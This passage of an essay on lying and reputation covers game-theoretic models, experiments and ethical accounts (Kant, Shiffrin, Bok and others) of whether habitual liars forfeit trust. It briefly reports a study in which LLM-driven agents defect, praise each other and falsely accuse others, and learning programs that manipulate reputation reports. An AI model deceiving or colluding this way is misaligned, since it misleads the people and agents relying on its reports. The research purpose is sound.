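A liar who gets caught may also be able to recover his reputation and use it again. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a sender who alone knows how much he dislikes lying. In the supplier's case, he sells to a series of buyers who each buy once and can see which of his earlier claims were true. One batch of steel in four is high grade. A buyer gains 1 from buying a high-grade batch and loses 1 from buying a low-grade one. The supplier gains 1 from each sale and loses *c* in discomfort from each lie. Pei first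 assumes that *c* is less than 1 for every type of supplier, so every type would lie to a buyer who believed him.

If buyers know how much he dislikes lying, the most he can earn on average over the long run is 0.25 a round, which he could also get by always telling the truth. He can do better if they think that he might be more scrupulous than he is. Write *p* for the share of high-grade batches and *C* for the highest cost of lying that buyers think possible. The best long-run average for a very patient supplier is then close to

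*p*[1 + (*C* − *c*)/(2*p* + *C*(1 − 2*p*))].

With *p* = 0.25, *C* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, this is about 0.42, or two thirds more than he would earn by being honest. The formula doesn't include the probability that he is the most scrupulous type, since buyers only have to think it possible.

The supplier can keep this up because even the most scrupulous type sometimes lies in the equilibrium that Pei constructs, though less often than the others. Each lie gives buyers some evidence that he is not the most scrupulous type, but it only partly damages his reputation, and he can rebuild it by telling the truth for a while before he lies again. If the most scrupulous type never lied, a single lie would show buyers that he was not that type, and he would lose his advantage for good.

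Each buyer cares only about her own purchase, so she buys whenever the seller's claim is likely enough to be true, and she has no reason to give up a good deal to discipline him for later buyers' sake. When *C* is close to 1, he can do almost as well as if he had committed in advance to passing off a third of his low-grade batches as high grade. Half of his claims of high grade would then be true, and buyers who believed them would break even on average. Buyers can keep dealing with a habitual liar without losing money, but he keeps nearly all of the benefit.

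Pei shows that less scrupulous suppliers can be worse off when buyers think a supplier might be very ethical, with a cost of lying above 1, even though one might expect that belief to give them more cover. The very ethical type gives moderately ethical suppliers someone better to imitate, which limits how often they can lie in equilibrium. The others then have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

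In such a supplier's record, a run of honest claims after a lie could mean that he has reformed or that he is only trying to regain buyers' trust. A single lie isn't enough to judge his character either, since even the most scrupulous supplier in the market might have told it.

How much a lie reveals about character also depends on why people in that position lie. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, gives the example of a professor who is told by several students that they are too sick to sit an exam. Some are sick, some are well but have another emergency, and some are shirking. A student with an emergency has more to gain from the lie, so even fairly scrupulous students will tell it. If emergencies become more common, the professor should think better of the average student who claims to be sick, even though some of the claims are still false.

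Suppose suppliers' dislike of lying is spread evenly from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. If customers tolerate delays and a false date gains a supplier only 2, only suppliers below 2 will lie, and their average is 1. If customers cancel at the first sign of delay and a false date gains him 8, everyone below 8 will lie, and their average is 4. A false date is therefore much weaker evidence of bad character in the second market. An effective threat of exclusion makes a proven lie stronger evidence, because it deters the more scrupulous suppliers first. But it also makes an unproven accusation weaker evidence, because fewer suppliers are lying and more of those the buyer suspects are innocent.

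## What happens when reports about who can be trusted are false?

So far the buyer has mostly judged suppliers by what she found out herself, but in a large market she will often have to rely on what other buyers tell her, and they can lie too. Vanderschraaf's slandering Fooles turned honest agents against one another by putting their victims on the blacklists they passed on. Biologists have studied the problem with models in which people help strangers only because it earns them a good reputation.

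### Help for people who help others

In indirect reciprocity, third parties who know a helper's reputation repay the help. Suppose the buyers in a port lend each other crews to unload ships. With each loan, the lender loses 1 and the borrower gains 3. The borrower may never have a chance to repay the lender, but other buyers hear about the loan and send the lender a crew when she needs one.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, modelled a population whose members meet in random pairs. One member of each pair can help the other, refuse, or pay to punish the other. Everyone has either a good or a bad reputation, and onlookers update the first member's reputation by an assessment rule, which says whether an action earns a good or a bad name. Four such rules appear often in this research:

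| Assessment rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

Only simple standing and stern judging let a buyer refuse a known cheat and keep her good reputation. Under scoring, she looks as bad as someone who refuses an honest neighbour. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls this the scoring dilemma. Under shunning, meeting a cheat damages her reputation whatever she does. Okada points out that even under the two rules that excuse a refusal, onlookers may not understand why she refused, and then they will think less of her.

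Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 64 rules that judge people by their action and the recipient's reputation. They found that a strategy of helping good people and refusing to help bad ones can resist invasion by other strategies only if refusing to help a bad person earns a good reputation. Wherever that strategy is stable, it also gives the population a higher average payoff than punishing people at a loss to oneself. This supports exclusion over harsher penalties, provided people know whom to exclude.

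### How many reputations can be wrong

Let μ be the chance that someone's reputation is wrong. A buyer who lends a crew to a neighbour in good standing ends up with a good name with probability 1 − μ. If she refuses, she still ends up with a good name with probability μ, by mistake. Suppose that she needs a crew herself once before anyone asks her again, and that others lend only to people with a good name. If a loan costs the lender *c* and is worth *b* to the borrower, lending pays when

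(1 − μ)*b* − μ*b* > *c*.

Writing *q* for 1 − 2μ, this becomes

*q* > *c*/*b*.

Ohtsuki and colleagues use *q*, the "social resolution", to measure how well a population can tell good people from bad. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation requires *q* to be greater than 1/3, so fewer than a third of reputations can be wrong. If half of them are wrong, *q* is zero and reputations no longer help people tell who is good.

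A small number of liars can use up this margin because honest people repeat what liars tell them. Suppose that a fraction λ of people reverse every report they pass on, and that each report passes through *k* people chosen at random. A report is then correct with probability [1 + (1 − 2λ)^*k*]/2, so *q* is (1 − 2λ)^*k*. If one person in ten reverses reports, *q* is 0.8 after one telling and 0.41 after four. After five it is just under 0.33, and lending is no longer worthwhile. Even if nine buyers in ten are honest, they can lose their reason to help each other if they know one another only through long chains of gossip.

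### Lies that cost the liar nothing

In some of Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, players kept private lists of reputations and made their own mistakes. These mistakes could destroy cooperation unless the players talked enough to bring their lists back into agreement. Players sometimes passed on a wrong opinion by accident, but they never lied.

In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) added liars to this model. Each of their 100 players reported honestly, called everyone good, called everyone bad, or reversed every reputation. Listeners adopted whatever opinion they heard. At the start, 80 per cent of players were honest and 80 per cent had a cooperative strategy. Strategies that earned more then spread through the population.

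Számadó and colleagues ran the simulation 1,700 times for each assessment rule, with benefits from one to five times the cost of helping. They counted the runs in which cooperation was still above 5 per cent after 10,000 generations:

| Assessment rule | Runs that survived, starting 80% honest and cooperative | Runs that survived, starting 90% honest and cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple standing** | 96 | 107 |
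| **Shunning** | 89 | 105 |
| **Scoring** | 2 | 2 |
| **Stern judging** | 0 | 0 |

Even under simple standing, cooperation collapsed in about 94 per cent of runs, but lies don't explain every collapse. In 100 of the runs for each rule, the helper lost at least as much as the recipient gained, so helping could not have been worthwhile even if every report had been true. Scoring and shunning also fail Ohtsuki and colleagues' conditions without any lies. In these simulations, cooperative players under those two rules took a loss to punish players labelled bad, instead of just refusing to help them, and lost their good name by doing so. The results for simple standing and stern judging are therefore better evidence about lying.

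Stern judging did worst even though it lets people refuse a cheat. One reason may be that it gives a lender a bad name with anyone who disagrees with her about the borrower. Suppose she lends to a neighbour she thinks is honest, but an onlooker has heard a false report that he is a cheat. The onlooker now thinks badly of her under stern judging, but still thinks well of her under simple standing. If she instead believes the false report and refuses to lend, a better-informed onlooker thinks badly of her under either rule.

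Cooperation collapsed because nothing in the model penalises false reports. Making a report neither lowers nor raises the speaker's payoff, so liars do as well as honest players and their number drifts at random. If they become common enough to push *q* below *c*/*b*, defecting yields a higher payoff than helping, and defectors take over. Honesty can last only if the liars happen to die out while they are still rare.

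These liars can be cooperators themselves. A buyer may lend her crew to every neighbour in good standing and still make it harder for the rest of the port to cooperate, because she reverses every report she passes on.

### Listeners who choose whom to believe

Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated players who could start rumours, pass them on and use them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared 39 strategies, including a group called Liars, who defected and told others that they were cooperative, and a group called Advisors, who cooperated and warned others about defectors.

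The Advisors could usually keep the Liars from taking over, even when the same two players seldom met twice. They failed when true rumours rarely reached them and false ones spread quickly. Players who based their cooperation on their own past experience also failed under those conditions, but Conditional Advisors, who passed on rumours only from players who had cooperated with them, still kept the Liars out. Choosing whom to believe can therefore protect cooperation from liars of this sort.

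However, a buyer who follows the conditional rule must ignore true warnings from anyone who has not yet dealt fairly with her. If she has dealt with only a tenth of the people she hears from, she will ignore most of what she hears. Számadó and colleagues add that the protection depended on players interacting often enough to check rumours against one another, and that liars increased when players interacted less.

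The conditional rule also works because every Liar in Nakamaru and Kawata's model is a defector who lies only about himself, so anyone who has treated the buyer well is probably a reliable informant. A supplier who always ships sound steel but spreads false stories about his rivals would pass this test. Nakamaru and Kawata assume the link between lying and defecting, but a buyer would need to establish it before she relied on it.

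It would be better to judge an informant by the accuracy of his earlier reports. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes something similar for computer programs that learn by trial and error. In its preliminary experiments, ten such programs played a game in which each could give up some of its own payoff to help another. The cooperation level was 0.726 when all of them reported reputations truthfully and 0.47 when they could manipulate their reports. The suggested remedy is for each program to keep a trust score for every neighbour, based on how well the neighbour's past gossip matched what the program later saw. This could expose a slanderer who always cooperates, but it still needs testing.

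Comparing several reports can also help expose false ones. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the players were programs run by large language models, and two of them always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Most of the models tested compared the public reports, discounted the false accusations and cooperated less with the two attackers. Here too, the liars were defectors, so their conduct helped the others identify them.

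A community could go further and give known false reporters a bad reputation. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, studied a similar penalty for people who don't contribute their share to maintaining the reputation system. They found that cooperation becomes stable under a broad range of conditions if those people get a bad image and others refuse to help them. But it is easier to see who has failed to contribute than who has lied. Számadó and colleagues point out that someone who claims to have caught a liar may be lying too, so the community would need someone to check the accusers as well.

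### What people do with gossip

Fonseca and Peters, in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, tested how well people detect false gossip and how they treat those who spread it. In their main experiment, 160 students played a trust game in groups of eight investors. In each of 24 rounds, an investor decided how much money to send to a new partner. The money tripled before it reached the partner, who returned the amount he had chosen. The investor then wrote a message about the partner for the next investor to meet him. Since the top four earners in each group won a bonus, investors had a reason to mislead one another.

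People reporting on a partner lied in 36 per cent of their messages, and overstated the money he returned about as often as they understated it. Investors sent more money to partners with better reports. After dealing with a partner, investors were right 62 per cent of the time about whether the message about him had been honest. This is better than the 54 per cent in Bond and DePaulo's review, but these investors could judge from the partner's behaviour as well as the words.

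Buyers caught false praise more easily than false accusations. A buyer who hears that a bad supplier is reliable orders from him and discovers that he isn't. If she hears that a good supplier is a cheat, she stays away and never gets the evidence that would clear him.

At the end of the experiment, each investor chose how much of 10 units to entrust to the person who had sent the latest message:

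| What the message said | Average amount entrusted to the sender |
|---|---|
| **Truth about a trustworthy partner** | 5.85 |
| **False criticism of a trustworthy partner** | 3.46 |
| **Truth about an untrustworthy partner** | 2.80 |
| **False praise of an untrustworthy partner** | 4.36 |

Investors trusted people who falsely criticised a good partner less than people who told the truth about one. But people who truthfully reported a bad partner received the least. The gap between them and people who falsely praised a bad partner fell just short of statistical significance, and only 22 investors had received such false praise. If the pattern holds up, people may lose trust by honestly warning others about cheats, even though a community cannot exclude cheats without those warnings.

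### Lying to improve one's own name

The liars in Számadó and colleagues' model had nothing to gain, but Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, simulated agents who lie to make themselves look honest. The agents talk in pairs about how honest they or others are. Each keeps a list of friends, who speak well of it, and a list of enemies, who don't. A lying agent can promote its friends and criticise its enemies. It also estimates what the listener already believes and states a slightly altered version of that belief, because a claim close to the listener's own opinion is harder to recognise as a lie.

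In Enßlin and colleagues' model, most agents have a 10 per cent chance of "blushing" when they lie, which reveals the lie. One of these agents has about a 65 per cent chance of blushing at least once if it tells ten lies. Even so, the researchers found that several malicious strategies, which they call manipulative, dominant and destructive, significantly raised an agent's reputation at the expense of others.

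The simulation is meant as a proof of concept with exaggerated characters, and its agents never play a social dilemma, so it can't show how much cooperation such lies would destroy. But if lying improves a liar's reputation, and people help those with good reputations, liars could spread without the luck they needed in Számadó and colleagues' model.

In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) ran an experiment with 140 students in Lausanne, some of whom could buy a better reputation. The students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours at once for 30 rounds. Between rounds they could drop a neighbour or propose a link to someone new. The only information they had about a neighbour or possible neighbour was a count of how many times that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. For 60 students, the counts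 were accurate. The other 80 could raise the count others saw for them, at a cost of 4 points per unit, and had to pay again each round.

A student who had cooperated once in five rounds could therefore spend 8 points to appear to have cooperated three times. Defecting against a neighbour who cooperated earned 10 points, so keeping one such neighbour was enough to recover the 8 points.

About 60 per cent of the students who could buy a better record rarely or never did. Antonioni and colleagues call them "reliables" and the rest "cheaters". The cheaters cooperated less, but they showed a record of about three out of five, which made them look much like everyone else. Even after paying for their false records, they earned about as much as students did when nobody could cheat, while the reliables earned less. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.271 with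 accurate records and 0.370 when students could buy false ones.

The overall level of cooperation hardly changed. It didn't collapse as it did in Számadó and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because false records cost money, nobody could damage another student's record, and the experiment lasted only 30 rounds. Antonioni and colleagues say they can't rule out a later decline. Anyone who looked only at the level of cooperation would have missed the harm, because the honest students were still cooperating while others took advantage of them.

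### Honest people who disagree

Reputations can also fail when nobody lies. If each buyer is right about any given neighbour 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two buyers will disagree about him 18 per cent of the time. Wu and Silva (2026) explain in *Gossip Agents* that theorists have found that such disagreement can undermine cooperation. No cooperative assessment rule is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Other theorists have worked out how much gossip a population needs before its members agree well enough to cooperate.

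Wu and Silva studied learning programs that averaged their opinions of one another with those of their neighbours, and varied how far the opinions travelled. This distance affected cooperation in both games in the study. In one, the programs gathered apples that grew back only if some were left, and spreading reputations led them to harvest more sustainably and earn more. But the programs always shared their actual opinions, so the study did not test dishonest reports.

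Gossip has to be plentiful to be useful. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) reached the same conclusion in a model where people use gossip to identify and ostracise defectors. It also found that dividing people into groups can reduce the effect of errors in transmission. If members of a community with liars gossip too little, they disagree about who deserves help, but a great deal of gossip can also spread each lie to more people.

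Forgiving people with bad reputations only partly solves the problem. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied rules that change the reputation of the person who receives help as well as the helper's. Forgiving rules increased cooperation but made it easier for defectors to invade, while unforgiving rules did the opposite. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, found that clearing people's records at random did not increase cooperation in a model where records of defection were accurate. Vanderschraaf's case for forgiveness does not apply to that model, because it depended on records containing mistakes.

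### When a false report does more harm than a defection

Suppose a buyer in the port refuses to lend a crew to an honest neighbour. The neighbour loses 3 and she saves 1, so together they are 2 worse off. If she instead tells ten others that he is a cheat, and each refuses him once as a result, the port loses 20. False praise causes no such direct loss, since a cheat gains more from a crew than the lender loses. But it lets the cheat get help without giving any, which weakens everyone's reason to earn a good name.

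Defecting and lying about someone else also affect reputations differently. When a buyer defects and others report it truthfully, she gets the bad name she deserves, μ doesn't rise, and the community can refuse to deal with her. A lie about someone else raises μ and so weakens the community's means of dealing with defectors.

How much this matters depends on how many reputations are already wrong. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, raising the share of wrong reputations from 5 to 7 per cent lowers *q* from 0.90 to 0.86, and lending still pays easily. Raising it from 32 to 34 per cent lowers *q* from 0.36 to 0.32, and lending no longer pays for any buyer in the port, including those who never heard the lie.

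A lie about someone else is a greater threat than a single defection when many people will act on it without checking, or when reputations are already so unreliable that a few more errors would make helping pointless. False accusations are especially dangerous because they discourage people from dealing with the accused and finding out that the accusations are false. But a rumour does little harm if everyone who hears it has traded with the accused for years, far less than a supplier does by disappearing with a large deposit.

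A buyer who refuses to trade with a slanderer may deter him, but she doesn't stop him from talking. His stories do damage when people believe them or pass them on, so she can limit the damage by doing neither. She can still buy his steel if it is sound, as long as she learns about his rivals from someone else.

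## What do ethical accounts say a liar forfeits?

A buyer may gain by shutting out a supplier who lies and still be treating him unfairly. Someone who thinks that liars forfeit their claim to be treated as partners would say that the buyer is not being unfair, because by lying the supplier lost something she would otherwise owe him.

She may owe him less than this assumes. Nobody has a right to a steel contract, and she could turn down an honest supplier because she prefers his rival's prices. If she alone refuses him, he loses nothing that was his. A ban by every buyer in the port is different, because it could leave him without a living, and he can fairly ask what he did to deserve it. He can also ask whether the buyers still owe him the truth, and whether they should listen when he tells them he has changed. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether people owe a wrongdoer the truth, but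 their answers bear on the other questions.

### Kant and the murderer's question

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Immanuel Kant recognized the view as his own and defended it in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), arguing that a person who cannot avoid answering yes or no must answer truthfully, however much harm may follow.

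Kant had two reasons for condemning lies. Timmermann (2025) explains, in his *Introduction* to a study of Kant's 1797 essay, that in his writings on virtue Kant treated every lie as self-degradation and truthfulness as a duty to oneself. In the essay, Kant put that reason aside and argued that a lie wrongs mankind in general, because liars do what they can to make people stop believing declarations, and contracts depend on declarations. The murderer in the essay's example has no complaint, since he had no right to force an answer.

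On Kant's view, the duty to be truthful doesn't depend on the hearer's conduct, so the buyer must be truthful even to a supplier who has lied to her five times. The supplier also keeps his claim to respect. *The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) quotes Kant's warning against a contempt that denies a wrongdoer all moral worth, because someone with no moral worth could never improve. Korsgaard writes that in the Kingdom of Ends, Kant's ideal community, "poor judgment does not disqualify anyone for citizenship."

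For Kant, a liar loses credibility. The buyer may therefore disbelieve the supplier's dates and decline his offers, but she must not lie to him or treat him as beyond reform.

She may also keep quiet. Augustine described a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Firmus told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he held to this under torture. Augustine saw that refusing to say whether the man was in a particular place could reveal that he was there, so he recommended saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." Kant ruled out such replies by supposing that the householder has to answer yes or no, but few buyers ever have to.

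Kant had been less strict earlier. An article in Public Discourse (2011) quotes his lectures on ethics: "Not every untruth is a lie". He said that if an enemy takes me by the throat and asks where I keep my money, I may answer falsely, because he would abuse the truth. Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, connects Kant's thinking to an early modern debate that separated wrongful lies from innocent false statements. One explanation of what makes a false statement innocent was that the hearer has no right to the truth.

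### A right to the truth

Constant held that duties correspond to rights, so we must tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant objected that truth is not a possession we can grant to one person and refuse to another.

Constant's principle permits lying to the murderer, but it gives little support for disqualifying liars. The murderer loses his right to the truth because of the harm he would do with it, even if he has never lied. A habitual liar who asks the way to the harbour keeps that right because he will do no harm with the answer.

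The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had developed a fuller version of the idea in *The Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought a lie wrongs the hearer by violating his right to judge freely. So a false statement is not a lie, in his strict sense, if the hearer has no such right, has given it up, or has a weaker claim than someone else, such as an innocent person whose life depends on the falsehood. Grotius did not permit false promises, even to an enemy, because a promise gives the other person a new right.

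In *On Duties*, Cicero praised the Roman general Regulus for keeping his oath to return to the Carthaginians, even though Regulus knew they would kill him. But Cicero also said that someone who promises pirates a ransom and doesn't pay it commits no fraud, even if he swore to pay. He argued that a pirate is the common enemy of everyone, so no oath can bind us to him.

Of these writers, Cicero comes closest to disqualifying someone completely, in the case of the pirate. But he excludes the pirate for preying on everybody, and he doesn't say that lying alone would put a man in the same position. Grotius disagreed even about pirates, arguing that anyone who knowingly bargains with one has waived the objection that the other party is a pirate. Hobbes later argued much the same about known covenant-breakers.

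Adam Smith took a middle position on a similar case, in which a highwayman forces a traveller to promise him money. As Timmermann recounts, Smith thought it absurd for a court to enforce the promise, but thought the traveller should still give it some weight. The traveller could break it if the sum was very large or paying it would ruin his family, but we would not want him as a friend if he took it lightly.

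Some writers allowed certain lies without claiming that the hearer had forfeited any right. Samuel Johnson thought we may mislead a murderer about which way a man has gone because we already have an obligation not to betray the man. MacIntyre (1994) cites Johnson as speaking for a tradition that permitted lying only for a just reason, which John Henry Newman described as "extreme, rare, great, or at least special". A supplier's five false dates are not such a reason to lie in return.

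If everyone who lied lost the right to be told the truth, few people would keep it for long. About 40 per cent of the Americans in Serota and colleagues' survey admitted lying at least once in the previous 24 hours. A defender of forfeiture therefore has to say which lies count and how much of the right a liar loses for each. It would be odd, for example, if a supplier who lied about a delivery date lost his right to hear the truth from his doctor.

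### Shiffrin on wrongdoers who stay in the community

Seana Shiffrin agrees with Kant that lying does not put people outside the moral community, but disagrees with him about why it is wrong. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she starts from the fact that people cannot look into one another's minds and have to rely on what others tell them. Hatzis (2019), in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, quotes her conclusion that "to lie is to sully the one road of authoritative access to oneself". She thinks this makes a lie wrong even if it deceives nobody and the speaker doesn't intend to deceive.

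Shiffrin allows false statements in "justified suspended contexts", where people have a good reason, which anyone could recognise, not to presume that a speaker means what she says. An actor on stage is in such a context, and so is a host reassuring a nervous guest. A murderer creates one too when he asks where his victim is, because telling him would make the speaker complicit in the crime.

Shiffrin's permission to lie covers only the information the murderer needs for the murder. According to Simpson's review of *Speech Matters*, she would not let the householder invent an elaborate story or pretend to help the murderer while working against him. She permits the lie because the true answer would help the murderer, and she doubts that anyone can forfeit the right to honesty about matters that bear on their own moral recovery.

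The philosopher Micah Schwartzman asked why a liar should still be protected from being lied to. If citizens cooperate by being truthful with one another, a liar has broken the terms, and it might seem fair for others to lie to him. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, replies that the liar is "a political equal in bad standing". Others may hold him to account, but when someone breaks a duty, the right remedy need not be for others to stop performing the same duty towards him. If someone hits you, she says, you should call the police instead of hitting back, unless you need to protect yourself. If a citizen fails to buy medical insurance, the state may fine him, but doctors should not refuse to treat him.

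Shiffrin holds that a suitable remedy condemns the wrong and encourages the wrongdoer to do better, while still respecting him as a person. Excluding him from a benefit can meet this test when he has failed to contribute work or money, as long as he can do without the benefit or get it elsewhere and the exclusion does little harm to anyone else.

By this test, the buyer may refuse the supplier's next contract if the supplier can sell his steel to others. A ban by the whole port would be much harder to justify, since it would take away his living and his workers' wages. Refusing to speak honestly with him would be worse still. Shiffrin thinks most wrongdoers can reform only with other people's help, and that this help depends on trust.

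Her view of promises differs from Cicero's for the same reason. Suppose a racketeer demands protection money from a shop-owner. If the shop-owner only repeats a promise he dictates, it has no moral force. But if she offers to hire his son instead, and he accepts, she has a moral reason to keep her word, although no court should enforce it. By keeping it, she shows him that people can still have obligations to him despite his conduct.

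*Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech* (Scanlon 2017) calls Shiffrin's book "remarkably rich, original, and insightful", but other philosophers have questioned how much damage lies do. Kate Greasley worries that, if lies are wrong because they damage trust, Shiffrin has given people a reason to lie convincingly, since an undiscovered lie leaves trust intact. Hatzis sees no evidence that trust is delicate enough to be damaged by a lie that deceives nobody. He says that people lie to each other all the time, and that Shiffrin herself asks for evidence from those who claim that regulating speech makes speakers censor themselves.

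Shiffrin answers that her argument is about the liar's motive, not measurable effects. If others knew the motive, it would be irrational for them to trust the liar, and people need rational trust to settle their conflicts without violence. Hiding the lie doesn't change the motive. This meets Greasley's objection, but an argument that doesn't depend on how lies affect trust can't show that excluding liars would restore trust.

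Shiffrin believes that communities can rebuild relations with violent people, so Simpson also asks why they could not rebuild relations with people who have tricked a murderer. He suggests that we always have a reason not to deceive wrongdoers, but that emergencies can outweigh it. His objection makes lying to wrongdoers easier to justify. It also counts against permanent disqualification, because it implies that relations can recover after deception as well as after violence.

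### Counting the costs of a lie

A consequentialist judges actions by their results, so would want the evidence that Hatzis asked for. Henry Sidgwick took this approach in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that if some well-meant deceptions are right, we can only tell which ones by weighing the benefits of each against the harm it would do to mutual confidence. He also found it strange that we might be allowed to kill to defend ourselves but not to lie when a lie would protect us better.

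Suppose a false delivery date saves the supplier 100. If 50 buyers hear about the lie and each spends 3 more on checking deliveries, together they lose 150, which is more than the supplier saved.

Sissela Bok made this shared harm central to *Lying* (1978), although she is not a strict consequentialist. She argued that liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to themselves and to general trust, which she compared to shared air and water. She proposed asking whether the liar could defend the lie in public to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. The supplier would have trouble defending his false dates to buyers who had paid crews to wait.

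On a consequentialist view, a liar doesn't forfeit anything just by lying. A ban must do more good than harm, and his losses count as much as anyone else's, as do those of honest suppliers whom buyers exclude by mistake. If inspections or deposits would protect buyers just as well with smaller losses overall, buyers should not ban him.

### How many lies make someone dishonest?

Virtue ethicists judge people by their settled character, so their view might seem the most natural basis for a rule about habitual liars. In *Honesty* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller describes an honest person as someone who is reliably disposed, for good reasons, not to distort the facts as she sees them. She can tell one lie without losing this disposition, just as a brave person can have a moment of fear without becoming a coward.

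In his description, Miller doesn't say how many lies would be too many, and counting lies would miss what he cares about. If fear of losing customers is what keeps a man from ever lying, he tells the truth for the wrong reason and so isn't honest in Miller's sense. He might start lying if his customers could no longer check up on him. Someone who lies every week to spare a sick relative's feelings may fall short of perfect honesty without having the vice of dishonesty.

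Miller also thinks that most people are neither honest enough to have the virtue nor dishonest enough to have the vice. A rule that admitted only people with the virtue would therefore exclude most people, including most of its enforcers. A rule that excluded only people with the vice would affect far fewer, but to apply it, a buyer would need to know a supplier's motives as well as his record.

A dishonest person forfeits his good name and the trust that comes with it. What others may do to him is a separate question. The buyer can truthfully call the supplier dishonest about dates and still owe him payment for the steel he has delivered.

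### Lying to a habitual liar

Suppose the buyer needs steel by the 20th. The supplier, who has delivered every order ten days late, asks her when she needs it. She is tempted to say the 10th.

Kant's essay forbids this lie, but she doesn't need it. She can refuse to discuss her schedule, or she can write the 10th into the contract as the delivery date and charge him for each day he is late. That date sets his deadline without making any claim about when she will use the steel.

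Korsgaard argues that Kant's own theory leaves more room for such lies. One of his tests for an action is whether it would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises. But a lie to a murderer who hides his intentions passes, because he assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer and would believe her answer even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard concludes that a deceiver puts himself in "a morally unprotected position".

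This permission fits a deceiver who thinks nobody has found him out much better than it fits a supplier with a public record of lying. If every buyer gave known liars a false deadline, the supplier would realise that the deadlines he was given were false and add the ten days back. The lie would then stop working and so fail the test. This defence of lying to known liars therefore becomes weaker as a market publishes its list of liars more widely.

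Another of Kant's tests is whether the other person could possibly agree to what we are doing to him. Korsgaard thinks every lie fails it, because a lie works only on someone who doesn't know it is a lie. She still allows lying to a liar in self-defence, since people don't have to let a liar use their honesty as a tool. She quotes Kant's lectures, where he calls such a lie "a weapon of defense" for someone who cannot save himself by staying silent. The buyer can't claim this excuse, because she can protect herself with a contract.

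Korsgaard also describes a philanthropist who pretends to take a survey to find people who deserve his money. Her argument doesn't forbid someone who sees through the pretence from lying to get some of it, but she thinks it would be better to tell the philanthropist that you know what he is doing. The buyer could likewise tell the supplier she has noticed that his dates are always off by ten days.

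On Constant's view, the supplier keeps his right to a true answer because knowing her real deadline would not help him injure anyone. Grotius might excuse her if both sides treated dates as opening bids, since the supplier would then have agreed not to rely on them, but her false date would then hardly deceive him. Cicero's exception for pirates doesn't cover a supplier who is late with his steel.

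Shiffrin objects to lying to liars because she thinks it is wrong in itself, weakens the basis on which other people trust one another, and makes it harder for the original liar to reform. The buyer's false deadline would also teach the supplier that deadlines mean nothing in her trade.

A consequentialist would compare the lie with other ways of getting the steel on time. If the supplier discovers the lie, he may ignore the buyer's next deadline when she really needs the goods. A late-delivery charge gives her similar protection without that risk. Bok, who devotes a chapter of her book to lying to liars, thinks a liar has weaker grounds for complaint when others lie to him. However, his lying does not remove the harm that lying back does to third parties or to the person who does it.

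The buyer might become a dishonest person if she made a policy of lying to everyone she considers a liar, though one false deadline would not make her one. Under such a policy, she would be training herself to distort the facts whenever she thought the hearer deserved it.

All of these accounts except Kant's essay could permit a lie that would save someone from a murderer, but none permits the buyer to lie to the supplier merely because the supplier is a habitual liar.

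### When the enforcers lie

Suppose the members of a market refuse to deal with anyone who has a record of lying, but think they may lie to such people. A buyer who lies to a liar in return now has a record of her own. If she does this every time she meets a liar, she becomes a habitual liar too. Anyone who follows the rule must then refuse to deal with her.

The rule could soon exclude nearly everyone. Suppose 5 per cent of the traders in a large market are habitual liars, and each trader has ten partners chosen at random. About 40 per cent of the honest traders have at least one partner who is a liar. If they lie to him in return before cutting him off, they acquire records of lying too, and their other partners may then lie to them and cut them off. If that happens, a trader still has a clean record after this second round only if none of her ten partners, and none of their 90 other partners,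 was a liar at the start. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

The market could add an exemption, so that a lie told to a known liar doesn't count. It would resemble the assessment rules that let people refuse a bad partner and keep their good name. But an onlooker would have to know that the hearer was a liar and that the speaker lied to him for that reason. The exemption would also reward false accusations. A supplier who wanted to cheat a rival could first spread the story that the rival was a liar, then lie to him freely.

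Kant describes a man who, when asked whether he means to tell the truth, first wants to consider possible exceptions, and calls him "already a liar (in potentia)", or a liar in the making. If a market barred people for being willing to lie, then by Kant's standard every trader who voted for the exemption would have to leave, and traders could not safely even discuss it.

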